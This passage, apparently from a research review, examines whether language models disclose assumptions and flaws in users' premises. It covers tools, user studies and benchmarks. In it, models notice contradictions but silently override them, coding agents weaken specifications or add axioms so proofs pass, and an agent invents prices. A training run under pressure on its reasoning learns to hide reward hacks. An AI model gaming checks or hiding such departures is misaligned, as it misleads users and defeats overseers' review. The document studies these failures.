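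The figures for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because suspicion alone doesn't reveal where an error is. The solutions had four to seven steps, so random guessing would find the right one about 14–25% of the time. The rise from 66.1% to between 79.3% and 85.2% suggests the interactive displays helped students check the reasoning.

It is unclear whether they helped with off-premise errors in particular. Each of the nine planted errors was of a different type, and one type, *context value*, involved misreading a number from the problem. The summary and colours should have been especially useful there because the correct number stayed in view. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for this or any other type. But each student saw only one error of each type, and with about 31 verdicts per format, a difference of less than 20 points would usually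 go undetected.

It's also unclear how much the summary contributed, because the interactive formats combined it with colours, a side-by-side layout and new ways of presenting the steps, and no group saw the summary alone. In a survey afterwards, 69–85% of students, depending on the format, rated the summary neutrally or positively, but these ratings are weak evidence that it helped them find errors.

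### How both results can be true

The different mixes of right and wrong answers don't explain the conflict by themselves. Applying the rates from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment to a mix of one right answer and nine wrong ones gives:

- without highlights: 0.1 × 78.8 + 0.9 × 72.2 ≈ 72.9% correct verdicts
- with highlights: 0.1 × 84.5 + 0.9 × 54.8 ≈ 57.8% correct verdicts

The first figure nearly matches the 73.5% that Zhou and colleagues measured for ordinary text. The second is far below the 80.6% they measured for interactive text, the display most like Highlighted Chain of Thought. Something else must have made colour harmful in one setting and harmless or useful in the other.

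The time limit is probably not the main reason, since students in both experiments averaged about a minute per answer. The task may matter more. Zhou and colleagues' students had to name the faulty step, so they had a reason to go through the solution. Nguyen and colleagues' students only had to give a verdict and could take reassurance from the colours. Students who kept finding errors may also have started to expect them, as Epping and colleagues' cell-image results suggest.

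The choice of facts could be just as important. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, the same model writes the reasoning and marks the facts, so its highlights can leave out a fact that its reasoning also missed. Zhou and colleagues used solutions with errors planted in the reasoning, next to a summary of the values in the original problem. The summary would therefore show the correct number even where the reasoning misread it.

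In the loan example, this favours a panel that quotes the user's phrase "simple interest" and keeps it next to the yearly charges. No restatement would reveal the forgotten repayment, though, because a faithful one contains only what the user wrote.

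## Can a model list the assumptions it added, and does the list help?

A list of assumptions could reveal the forgotten repayment, because the model added the assumption "no repayments so far". Models can produce such lists, but in the main test on code they missed or misdescribed about a third of the assumptions. In two small experiments, people who could inspect or edit assumptions felt more confident or more in control, but they didn't reliably catch more errors. The research on models covers disclosure, the first step of the chain, while the two experiments cover the later steps, from reading a disclosure to acting on it.

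### Finding the assumptions in a program

Wu's tool AssumptionMiner looks for implicit assumptions in model-written code. A choice counts as an implicit assumption if the prompt left it open, the code embodies one option, and at least one other option would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently on some input the prompt allows.

In the loan example, "no repayments so far" would qualify, but compounding would not, because it conflicts with the request. Reporting such conflicts is a separate task. The third part of the definition is hard to apply to performance choices. A slow search and a fast one return the same result, so a choice between them qualifies only if running time counts as behaviour. Performance choices make up 22% of the assumptions in Wu's own benchmark.

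The tool first gives a model the prompt and the finished code. The model lists as assumptions every decision the prompt didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. Software then links each assumption to the lines that implement it by searching the relevant parts of the code for words from the assumption's description. If the user changes an assumption, a model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side.

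Wu's main example is the login system with weakly protected passwords. The user asks only for a system that checks credentials and returns a session token. AssumptionMiner lists five assumptions: the code stores passwords with MD5, its tokens never expire, it raises a bare error after three failed attempts, it keeps sessions only in memory, and it searches users one by one. The user accepts four and replaces MD5 with bcrypt, a stronger method. The tool then rewrites only the password function.

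Across the benchmark, AssumptionMiner changed less code than the alternatives, but only 83.3% of the programs it edited still compiled, whereas all of them did when a model edited or rewrote the whole code. Most failures happened because a change for one assumption broke code that belonged to another. Reviewers who follow a link from an assumption to its code will also often be sent to the wrong lines, since the standard version found the right ones for 56.9% of assumptions on the tasks that people had checked.

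### How much do the lists leave out?

The benchmark has 180 short programming tasks with 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task. Wu scored the lists with *F1*, which combines two measures:

- precision = correct items / items listed
- recall = correct items / items in the reference list
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 requires a list that is both accurate and complete. The best F1 without GPT-4o, which had written the reference lists, came from combining two open models. The combination scored 0.816 when an item only had to belong to the right category, such as error handling, and 0.662 when it also had to describe the right decision.

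The higher score is weak evidence that the models understood the code. Assumptions about input, output format, errors and performance appear in 86%, 75%, 81% and 76% of the tasks. A program that ignored the code and always listed one of each would make 720 guesses and get about 572 right:

F1 = 2 × 572 / (720 + 676) ≈ 0.82

The lower score is therefore the relevant one. The combined models listed 689 items, so 0.662 corresponds to about 452 correct ones. The list for a typical program has two or three correct items and one or two that are wrong or redundant, and it misses at least one. The score is approximate because software judged whether two descriptions matched, and it agreed with a person in 24 of 30 test cases.

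The models may omit more assumptions than these results show, because anything GPT-4o left out of its reference lists doesn't count as missing. Two developers, one of them the author, checked the lists for 30 of the tasks and removed two invalid assumptions but added none. The leading models of 2026 may do better than the older or smaller ones tested here.

The benchmark contains only five security assumptions, too few to estimate reliably how often models find them. One of the two open models listed seven assumptions and found three of the five, and the other listed ten and found four. In one case, a model listed the assumption that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code had no expiry. An invented assumption like this could be worse than an omission, since it would reassure a reviewer about a protection that doesn't exist.

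Omissions are most harmful when reviewers treat the list as complete and stop reading the code. Suppose the list includes the harmful assumption two thirds of the time. Let *g* be the rise in the reviewer's chance of catching the error when the list includes it, and *l* the fall when it doesn't. The list helps overall only if:

(2/3) × *g* > (1/3) × *l*, so *g* > *l*/2

If the list raised the chance of catching an error by 20 percentage points when it was complete, but lowered it by 50 when it was incomplete, reviewers would do better without it. Nobody has measured the gain, *g*, or the loss, *l*. No developer has used AssumptionMiner in a study, and Wu leaves open whether it would improve developers' decisions.

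### What models assume about their users

Models also make assumptions about the person asking. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to state these in two ways. In the open version, a model gives the three descriptions of the user it considers most likely, with a probability for each. In the structured version, it scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as whether the user wants emotional support, wants information or is right. GPT-4o scored a user whose boyfriend had deleted all photos of her at 0.85 for wanting emotional support and 0.8 for wanting validation.

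To test whether these scores relate to a model's internal activity as it processes a request, the researchers used *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a score from that activity. For Llama-70B, the probes separated high scores from low ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to assume, or not to assume, that the user wanted something, the predictions of nearly all the probes moved in the expected direction.

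This is evidence that the scores correspond to information in the model, but not that a model accurately reports its own assumptions. Many of the probes used one model's activity to predict another model's scores, such as Llama's activity to predict Gemini's scores. For the smaller Llama-8B, the best probes used scores from Llama-70B, because Llama-8B's own scores were too poor. Cheng and colleagues also note that the probes may have picked up features of the user's language that accompany an assumption, rather than the assumption itself.

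The researchers then changed the models' behaviour by *steering*, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the internal activity:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

Here *h* is the activity, *v* is the direction for one assumption, and *α* sets the strength, with negative values weakening the assumption. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted validation or support made replies less flattering. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made models slightly less likely to accept a doubtful premise, which is the effect most relevant here. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies vaguer.

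Steering only slightly reduced the general quality of replies, as scored by a model that predicts how people would rate them. Within the range tested, the score fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when the researchers steered against flattery directly. But steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual questions and on questions containing false beliefs about cancer. The method seems to change how a model treats a user more than whether its facts are right.

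Asking a model to state its assumptions can change its answer. In some cases, models gave more flattering replies after scoring the user. Stating an assumption could therefore strengthen it, at least if the model does so before answering. Cheng and colleagues never showed the stated assumptions to users, so it's unknown whether people would correct them.

### Do people find more errors?

The best-known test of editable assumptions comes from data analysis. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, asked 18 experienced Python users to complete six tasks with three interfaces, all running on GPT-4 Turbo:

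- The conversational interface listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them. Users could only send another message.
- The phase-by-phase interface showed editable assumptions about each relevant column of data, then an editable plan, then the code.
- The step-by-step interface split the task into small goals, each with its own editable assumptions and code.

The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one, it had to find the top-rated Nivea products but failed to recognize the brand's sub-brands. Participants knew they were responsible for finding mistakes, and they told the experimenter when they believed the result was correct.

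| Interface | Declared correct with errors left | Not solved in 15 minutes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 13 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 543 s |
| Phase by phase | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 658 s |
| Step by step | 8 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 588 s |

Fewer people declared a wrong result correct with the editable interfaces, but the differences were not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the step-by-step interface compared with the conversational one runs from about 7 points worse to 35 points better, even if every task is treated as independent. The step-by-step interface also had the most unsolved tasks, and participants who ran out of time may never have declared a result. Adding the two kinds of failure gives totals of 14, 12 and 12 for the three interfaces, although one task could count as both.

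Users' opinions were more favourable. They felt significantly more in control with both editable interfaces and found it easier to check and correct the AI. One participant said that editable assumptions made them more critical, whereas with fixed ones they would "just go with it". That benefit is plausible, but the study couldn't isolate it because the editable interfaces also let users change the code and ask side questions. All three interfaces listed assumptions, so the study didn't test whether having a list is better than having none. It also couldn't measure false alarms, since the AI's first result was always wrong.

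Kazemitabaar and colleagues also report that when users edited an assumption, the model's code sometimes didn't seem to reflect the edit. In the loan example, the user could correct "no repayments" to "2,000 euros repaid" and still get 11,800 euros, even though the list of assumptions now looked right.

A more recent paper, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), compared reviewing with and without a list of assumptions. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, from an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. For four answers, they saw the agent's ordinary log of actions and screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a list of its assumptions, a checklist of the task's requirements, and links from both to the evidence. The paper reports that 72.9% of verdicts were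 correct with the log alone and 77.1% with the additions. Its other figures imply the counts below.

| Measure | Ordinary log | With list, checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
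| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

The additions didn't reduce misses. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. People rejected wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, though that difference is uncertain too.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was a useful signal. With the additions, they were about equally sure of both, so a reviewer would not have the extra doubt that might prompt them to look again at a wrong answer or ask a colleague.

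The checklist alone could mislead people, so the assumptions may not be to blame. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. One participant accepted the results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, but an assumption can sound sensible to a reviewer and still be wrong for the person who asked. The participants were also judging questions someone else had written, and several said the assumptions would be more useful in their own work.

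An earlier study in the same paper looked more promising. Twelve people caught 15 of 23 wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, 12 of 23 with a cited summary and 9 of 23 with a flowchart. But each format came with different questions, and the questions shown with the list may have been easier.

### Stating an assumption or asking first

A model that isn't sure what the user meant can also ask. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. The model can ask which cities and what means of transport the user has in mind, or it can include its assumptions in the answer by saying that the *flight* from Venice, *Italy*, to Paris, *France*, takes an hour and 50 minutes. A user planning to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, will see at once what to correct.

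*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how well 11 coding agents ask clarifying questions. It used three versions of each of 750 programming problems: one with the goal removed, one with some technical conditions removed, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one. A simulated user answered the agents' questions from a script. The table shows how many of the missing premises six of the agents recovered, and the average turn in which they recovered them.

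| Agent | Missing premises recovered | Average turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 |

GPT5-Coder tended to ask its questions together in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for a reply and then ask about the sort order. The average turn at which an agent recovered a premise can mislead, because it leaves out premises the agent never recovered. Aider looks quick by this measure, but it failed to recover most of the premises it needed.

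These results probably overstate how often agents ask questions in normal use, because the researchers instructed them to seek clarification. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) notes that the coding agent Claude Code asks clarifying questions only sporadically. Every ClarEval problem also had something missing, so the benchmark did not penalize agents that habitually ask needless questions, which users dislike.

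Asking the user can make a very large difference when important information is missing. In a separate ClarEval test, GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the problems when it had to guess and 89.0% when it received the missing information. The second figure is an upper limit, since reaching it would require the model to ask for everything it needs and the user to answer perfectly.

Which option costs the user less depends on how likely the assumption is to be wrong and what happens if it is. Suppose answering a question costs *q* and reading a stated assumption costs *r*. The assumption is wrong with probability *p*, and the user notices this with probability *d*. Redoing the work then costs *c*, while an unnoticed error costs *h*. Asking is cheaper if:

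*q* < *r* + *p* × [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

For example, suppose, using invented values, that a question takes a minute to answer, an assumption takes 0.1 minutes to read, redoing the work takes five minutes, and an unnoticed error wastes an hour. If users always notice a wrong assumption, the model should ask only when the assumption is more than 18% likely to be wrong. If they notice half the time, that threshold falls to about 3%. The formula assumes that the user answers the question correctly. The benefit of stating assumptions instead of asking therefore depends on users noticing the wrong ones, and in the web-agent experiment they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

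A question also disrupts the work more when nobody is there to answer it. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of 12 participants wanted to leave the agent working and come back later, so a question would stop the work until they returned. Yet six of the 12 liked the agent's questions and wanted more of them, and two asked for them all at once. When a result is quick to produce and easy to redo, stating assumptions may suit people better than asking about them. Several participants in a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues preferred to see a result before correcting anything.

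Some assumptions can't be settled in advance by either method. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use the agent to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets for a family. When the agent couldn't find the price for a child, it often made up an estimate. It couldn't have asked about this before starting, because it had to look for the price to find out it was missing. Three of the six people affected noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

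### Choosing which assumptions to list

A complete list of assumptions would quickly become unreadable as programs get longer. The programs in Wu's benchmark average 10.7 lines and 3.8 assumptions. At that rate, a 300-line program would contain more than 100 assumptions.

The user studies suggest that even much shorter lists can be too long. Participants in the data analysis study felt significantly more overwhelmed by the phase-by-phase interface, which showed assumptions and statistics for every relevant column, than by the conversational one. One complained that some of the assumptions had nothing to do with the task. A participant in the web-agent experiment predicted that, with so many requirements, they would check only some. No study varied only the number of assumptions, so there is no evidence for a particular limit.

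A sensible rule is to put first the assumptions that are most likely to be wrong in a way that matters. Multiplying the chance of each alternative by its effect on the answer gives a rough ranking. The table does this for the correct loan total of 11,800 euros, with invented probabilities:

| Assumption | Alternative | Amount owed | Chance | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repayments | 2,000 euros of the original sum repaid after a year | 9,560 euros | 10% | 224 euros |
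| The 6% is yearly | The 6% is monthly | 31,600 euros | 0.1% | 19.80 euros |
| Each year counts as one full year of interest | The lender charges by the day and divides by 360 | 11,825 euros | 5% | 1.25 euros |

The repayments clearly belong at the top of the list, and most users could do without the last item. The monthly rate would change the answer most, but it is so unlikely that it may not be worth listing. For the login system, the password method would rank well above search speed for the same reasons.

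Getting a model to estimate these values is the hard part. AssumptionMiner asks its model to rate each assumption's severity and shows the ratings in red, amber and green, but Wu didn't test whether the ratings were right. Stoica and colleagues suggest generating several answers and comparing them. This would reveal choices the model makes inconsistently but, like other comparisons of repeated attempts, would miss an assumption the model makes every time.

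The web agent made one such assumption about where its users lived. The Seattle Aquarium's website has a box that local residents can tick to see their price, and the agent consistently left it unticked. A children's museum in the same city lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed the user was a resident. Only two of the 12 people who asked about the aquarium noticed the assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

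## Will a model say where it departed from the user's facts?

Models often don't say where they departed from the user's facts unless someone asks. In the main test of this, models mentioned a flaw in the user's request about a quarter of the time on their own and two thirds of the time when the request told them to look for one. How the user asks may also matter, because coding agents did better work after a request for advice than after a direct question about departures. Even when a model does report a departure, it can omit the premise that shaped the answer, so some checks don't rely on the model's report. This evidence covers disclosure, the first step of the chain, and none of the studies measured whether a flag led a person to reject a wrong answer.

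### Noticing a contradiction without mentioning it

A request that contradicts itself is a good test of flagging, because a model can't give a single answer without going against something the user wrote. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, built a benchmark of 1,200 flawed mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition level. They had GPT-4.1 plant four kinds of flaw:

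| Flaw | How it enters the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory premise | A new condition conflicts with an existing one | A school has twice as many boys as girls, and also three times as many |
| Contradictory inference | A new statement conflicts with what follows from the others | A quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn comes to 182 yards |
| Flawed partial solution | The user asks the model to finish a solution that contains an error | "100 − 60 = 30" |
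| Irrelevant question | The user asks about a different step of a solution that contains an error | The solution uses 60% of a tree instead of 80%, and the user asks why the last step multiplies by the price |

The first two are conflicts between stated premises. The other two are mistakes in work the user supplied, which a model may repeat or correct without saying so.

Each flawed problem came in two versions, one with an added instruction to check the premises and report any errors. Another model, o3-mini, judged whether the reply identified the flaw. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

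| Model | Mentioned the flaw unprompted | Mentioned it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

Across all 15, the averages were 25.6% and 66.3%. Reasoning made no consistent difference. The three Qwen3 models mentioned flaws 6 to 11 points more often with reasoning switched on, but DeepSeek R1 mentioned them 21 points less often than DeepSeek V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Models mentioned direct contradictions most often and errors in a partial solution least often. They also mentioned fewer flaws as the mathematics got harder.

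The higher rates may come with false alarms, in which a model told to check for errors reports one that isn't there. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, because they never gave the instruction to check with an intact problem. The models they tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may point out more errors without being asked.

Some of the silent replies did no harm. One problem had dollar signs on its prices and an added statement that they were in euros, but this mismatch doesn't change how many books each child gets. In another, the user's partial solution gave 20% of $75 as $30. DeepSeek V3 used the correct $15 without comment and reached the right total. Both replies counted as failures. The second correction was useful, but a user who isn't told about the mistake could repeat it.

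When a reply doesn't mention a flaw in the user's facts, the model may have missed the flaw or may have noticed it and left it out. DeepSeek R1 noticed the flaw in the yarn problem but left it out of its reply. The problem stated that Mariah used a quarter of a skein and her grandmother used half, that a skein has 364 yards, and that Mariah used 182 yards. A quarter of a skein is only 91 yards. R1's chain of thought returned to this conflict repeatedly, considered a misprint or a bad translation, and included the words "So that contradicts." R1 then dismissed Mariah's quarter as a distraction and answered that the two had used 364 yards together. Using the quarter would have given a total of 273 yards.

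R1's final answer described Mariah's 182 yards as half a skein. A reader who remembered writing "a quarter" could have spotted the change, but the answer included no note about it.

o4-mini did something similar with a campus where the number of students doubles every month. The request stated that the total at the end of May was the initial ten students times 2³, although five months of doubling would make it 2⁵. The reasoning mentioned a possible "mix-up", but the answer was simply 70 additional students. Five doublings would have added 310.

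Two selected cases can't show how common this is. Fan and colleagues offer a better indication. They found that R1 suspected a missing fact in nearly all the school problems that had one, but usually answered anyway. The gap between prompted and unprompted rates is weaker evidence, because telling a model to check also makes it search more thoroughly.

R1's reply lengths are consistent with it having detected the flaws. On the easiest problems, its replies averaged 956 tokens when the problem was intact and 2,590 when it was flawed. With the instruction to check, the average for flawed problems dropped to 1,014. Much of the extra text apparently consisted of attempts to reconcile the conflict, which ended sooner when the instruction allowed R1 to report the conflict.

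DeepSeek V3's reply about the school includes a usable flag. It identifies the conflict between the two ratios of boys to girls, explains that the second is used because it is more specific, and gives an answer of 48 teachers. The user can see which premise the answer depends on and can object. The reply would have been even better if it had included the answer from the first ratio, which is 36 teachers.

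### Problems that surface only when someone asks

Agents on long projects make many more choices than a model solving a school problem, and they produce far more text, which makes a problem easier to miss. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes 102 days of work with Claude Code agents to prove that xv6, a small operating system for teaching, is correct. The proofs came to about 1.6 million lines, and a program called Rocq checked every step.

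They write that agents sometimes "knew" of a substantial issue but didn't mention it until asked. Near the end, expecting a yes, they asked an agent whether all the projects were complete and told it to archive the documents of those that were. The agent replied that one project, crash safety, was unfinished. A crash-safety theorem should guarantee that the files on the disk remain consistent after a power failure. The project's theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it guaranteed nothing about the files that were on the disk when the power failed.

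However, an agent had already disclosed this premise in a design document. It was a single bullet point among many low-level details, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read the whole document. The question worked because the agent had to decide whether the project was finished, and the answer depended on that bullet point. A request for another status report might have produced another long document.

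Kaashoek and Zeldovich also regularly replaced agents. They had an agent record its progress in a document, then started a new agent and asked it to explain the state of the project, the open problems and its plan. This often revealed an assumption that had been blocking the work.

Some departures were harder to uncover by asking. One agent, unable to prove that a function was correct, changed the operating system's code and added an *axiom*, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. This hid a bug that the agent hadn't noticed and so couldn't have reported. Early in the project, agents also rewrote the specification of a function to make the proof easier, sometimes weakening it until it guaranteed almost nothing. The researchers reduced this by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, so that agents could tell which files to leave alone. These observations come from a single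 project, and there is no count of how often each problem occurred.

### Asking for advice instead of mistakes

Wang and Zhang studied how the question should be put. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, start from a particular kind of departure. *Satisficing* is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. An agent shows *specification satisficing* if three things are true:

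1. It considers an option that meets a requirement in the task description.
2. It commits to a different option that doesn't meet the requirement.
3. It accepts the second option because of premises of its own.

Let *D* be the task description, *r* the requirement and *B* the set of premises the agent holds when it makes its choice. The agent rejects an option that satisfies *r* given *D* and chooses one that fails *r* given *D* but satisfies it given *B*. The *reason* is whatever part of *B* doesn't follow from *D*.

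This is narrower than a deviation, because the agent must have considered a faithful option. A model would qualify if it considered simple interest and then reasoned its way to compound interest, but not if it overlooked "simple interest" altogether. In the first case, it could in principle report the choice.

Wang and Zhang distinguish four kinds of reason. The examples below assume a user asked for a program to calculate simple interest on loans. The last two columns show the number of reported choices of each kind on 113 programming tasks.

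| Reason | Example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | "Simple" probably just means a loan without fees | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Users will only enter one-year loans, where both methods agree | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | The compound total is close enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | The user also wants totals to match the bank's, and the bank compounds | 13 | 23 |

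#### The two steps

The SATISFIX method interrupts the agent once, just before it starts writing code. The first message is a question written as if it came from the people who maintain the task description and may revise it. In answer, the agent lists each requirement it concluded it could handle differently from how the description states it, along with its choice and its reason.

The idea is that an agent trying to finish a task has no reason to report a choice it has already accepted. An adviser helping to improve the description has a reason to mention the choice, and can do so without calling it a mistake.

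The second step tells the agent that the message did not come from the maintainers and that the description still applies. The agent then lists alternatives to every reported choice and plans how to check each one against the description, without deciding anything yet. A final message tells it to carry out the checks, keep or change each choice, and finish the task.

One task concerned a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. When some fields fail to convert, a function called *refine* should repair them with new data while preserving the fields that had converted. The agent first considered the correct approach, which was to apply the new data only to the failed fields. It then chose to merge everything, which could overwrite good fields, and in its reasoning called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The resulting code failed two of 69 tests.

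With SATISFIX, the agent reported that its choice violated "a strict reading" of the requirement. It went back to the first option, and the code passed all 69 tests.

#### Did it work?

On the 113 tasks, the average pass rate of an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna rose from 44.25% to 50.22% over four runs. The standard deviations between runs were 2.98 and 2.64 points, so the uncertainty in the difference is:

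standard error = √((2.98² + 2.64²) / 4) ≈ 2.0 points

A gain of six points is three times that, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it, although a different set of tasks could give a larger or smaller gain. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved by 3.8 points and Qwen3.8-27B by 5.5.

More familiar forms of self-checking helped less. Having the agent check its work against each requirement produced no gain, and two other methods added about two points each. One of those two, Self-Refine, cost more than twice as much per task as SATISFIX.

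To find out which part of SATISFIX mattered, Wang and Zhang removed or replaced its steps:

| What the agent had to do before coding | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 43.4% | 49 |
| Answer a direct question about departures, then reconsider | 43.4% | 49 |
| Review its plan for mistakes | 44.2% | 50 |
| Report departures as an adviser, without reconsidering | 47.8% | 54 |
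| Report departures as an adviser, then reconsider | 49.6% | 56 |

Asking the agent directly didn't help. Having it report as an adviser accounted for five of the seven extra tasks, even when nobody told it to reconsider. Wang and Zhang suggest that writing the report can bring a choice back to the agent's attention.

However, these figures come from single runs. Given the variation above, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the 6.2-point advantage over the direct question is suggestive but far from certain. The comparison also scored the finished code, not the reports, so it doesn't show that the direct question produced fewer admissions. The agent might have admitted its departures and still left them in the code.

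The reports would need sorting before a person could use them. GPT-5.6-Luna reported satisficing in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported it in 105. Two AI agents classified the reported choices, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. They judged only what each report described, and they included cases where the agent was still undecided. They did not judge whether the finished code would have broken the requirement, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

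With GPT-5.6-Luna, SATISFIX's gains came mainly on tasks where the model reported and reconsidered such a choice. SATISFIX passed 55.7% of those 61 tasks, compared with 47.1% for the unmodified agent, and the two were less than two points apart on the other 52. But reconsidering many choices at once may do more harm than good. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more choices, SATISFIX passed 44.4% and the unmodified agent 54.2%.

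The agent, not a person, read and acted on these reports. They would suit a reviewer, since they pair each requirement with the agent's choice and reason, and arrive before there is any code to redo. But a reviewer might find "likely acceptable" as persuasive as the agent did. Another drawback is the false claim about the sender. SATISFIX sends a correction and an apology in the next message, but Wang and Zhang didn't measure whether the false claim changes how an agent treats later messages.

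### Does the report name the premise the model used?

A flag helps only if it identifies the premise behind the answer. Researchers call an account of a model's reasoning *faithful* if it matches what produced the answer. They can't observe that directly, so they often test for it by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, they can check whether the model mentions it.

Reasoning models do better on this test than other models, but not well enough to rely on. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint. On average, R1 mentioned the hints it had used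 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. R1's rate differed between the two studies, so it depends on how the model is tested.

Models may also be selective about what they mention. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If the same holds for users' facts, a model would be least likely to mention the changes it treats as improvements, such as replacing "simple" with "compound" because lenders usually compound. That is an extrapolation, since a hint about the answer is different from a fact in the request.

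For a reviewer, an unfaithful reason is less of a problem than a missing premise. Suppose the model writes "I compounded because many lenders do", but it actually compounded because most of the loan problems in its training data were compound. The stated reason is wrong, but the user still learns that the model compounded the interest and can reject the answer. Hint tests don't separate these two failures cleanly. *Lie to Me* also cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, because reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor. A list of assumptions that is accurate but omits the compounding would have that fault.

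Penalizing a model for what it writes can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model was learning to take *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of these shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with them fell by 61% in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

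For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the total grew by 26%, it took 126 at the end, mentioning about 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. By this rough calculation, the penalty only slightly reduced the number of shortcuts the model mentioned, while the number it left unmentioned quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. These shortcuts were not changes to a user's facts, but a developer who penalized models for admitting such changes could get the same result.

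### Checks that don't rely on the model's word

#### Changing a fact

The simplest independent check is to change a stated fact and see whether the answer changes as it should. This applies the logic of the hint tests to the user's own premises, and it works without any information about the model's reasoning. The table shows the check on a model that always compounds the loan's interest. For the original request, the correct total is 11,800 euros, but the model gives 11,910.16 euros.

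| Change to the request | Correct new total | Model's new total | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Simple" becomes "compound" | 11,910.16 | 11,910.16 | The model's answer hasn't moved |
| Three years become four | 12,400.00 | 12,624.77 | The extra year adds 714.61 euros instead of 600 |
| 6% becomes 7% | 12,100.00 | 12,250.43 | The extra point adds 340.27 euros instead of 300 |
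| Three years become one | 10,600.00 | 10,600.00 | Nothing, if they look only at the new total |

Only the first change reveals the error without any calculation. The next two require the reviewer to know how much the answer should change, and the last could be falsely reassuring. So the check depends on choosing the right fact, and a reviewer who already suspected the word "simple" could just ask about it. Software could avoid this problem by altering every stated fact in turn, but this would take many more runs.

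A single pair of runs can also mislead, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose the word "simple" has no effect and the model compounds the interest at random in half of its runs. The two runs will then differ with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so half the time the word will seem to have made a difference. Running each version several times would show that both produce the compound total about equally often.

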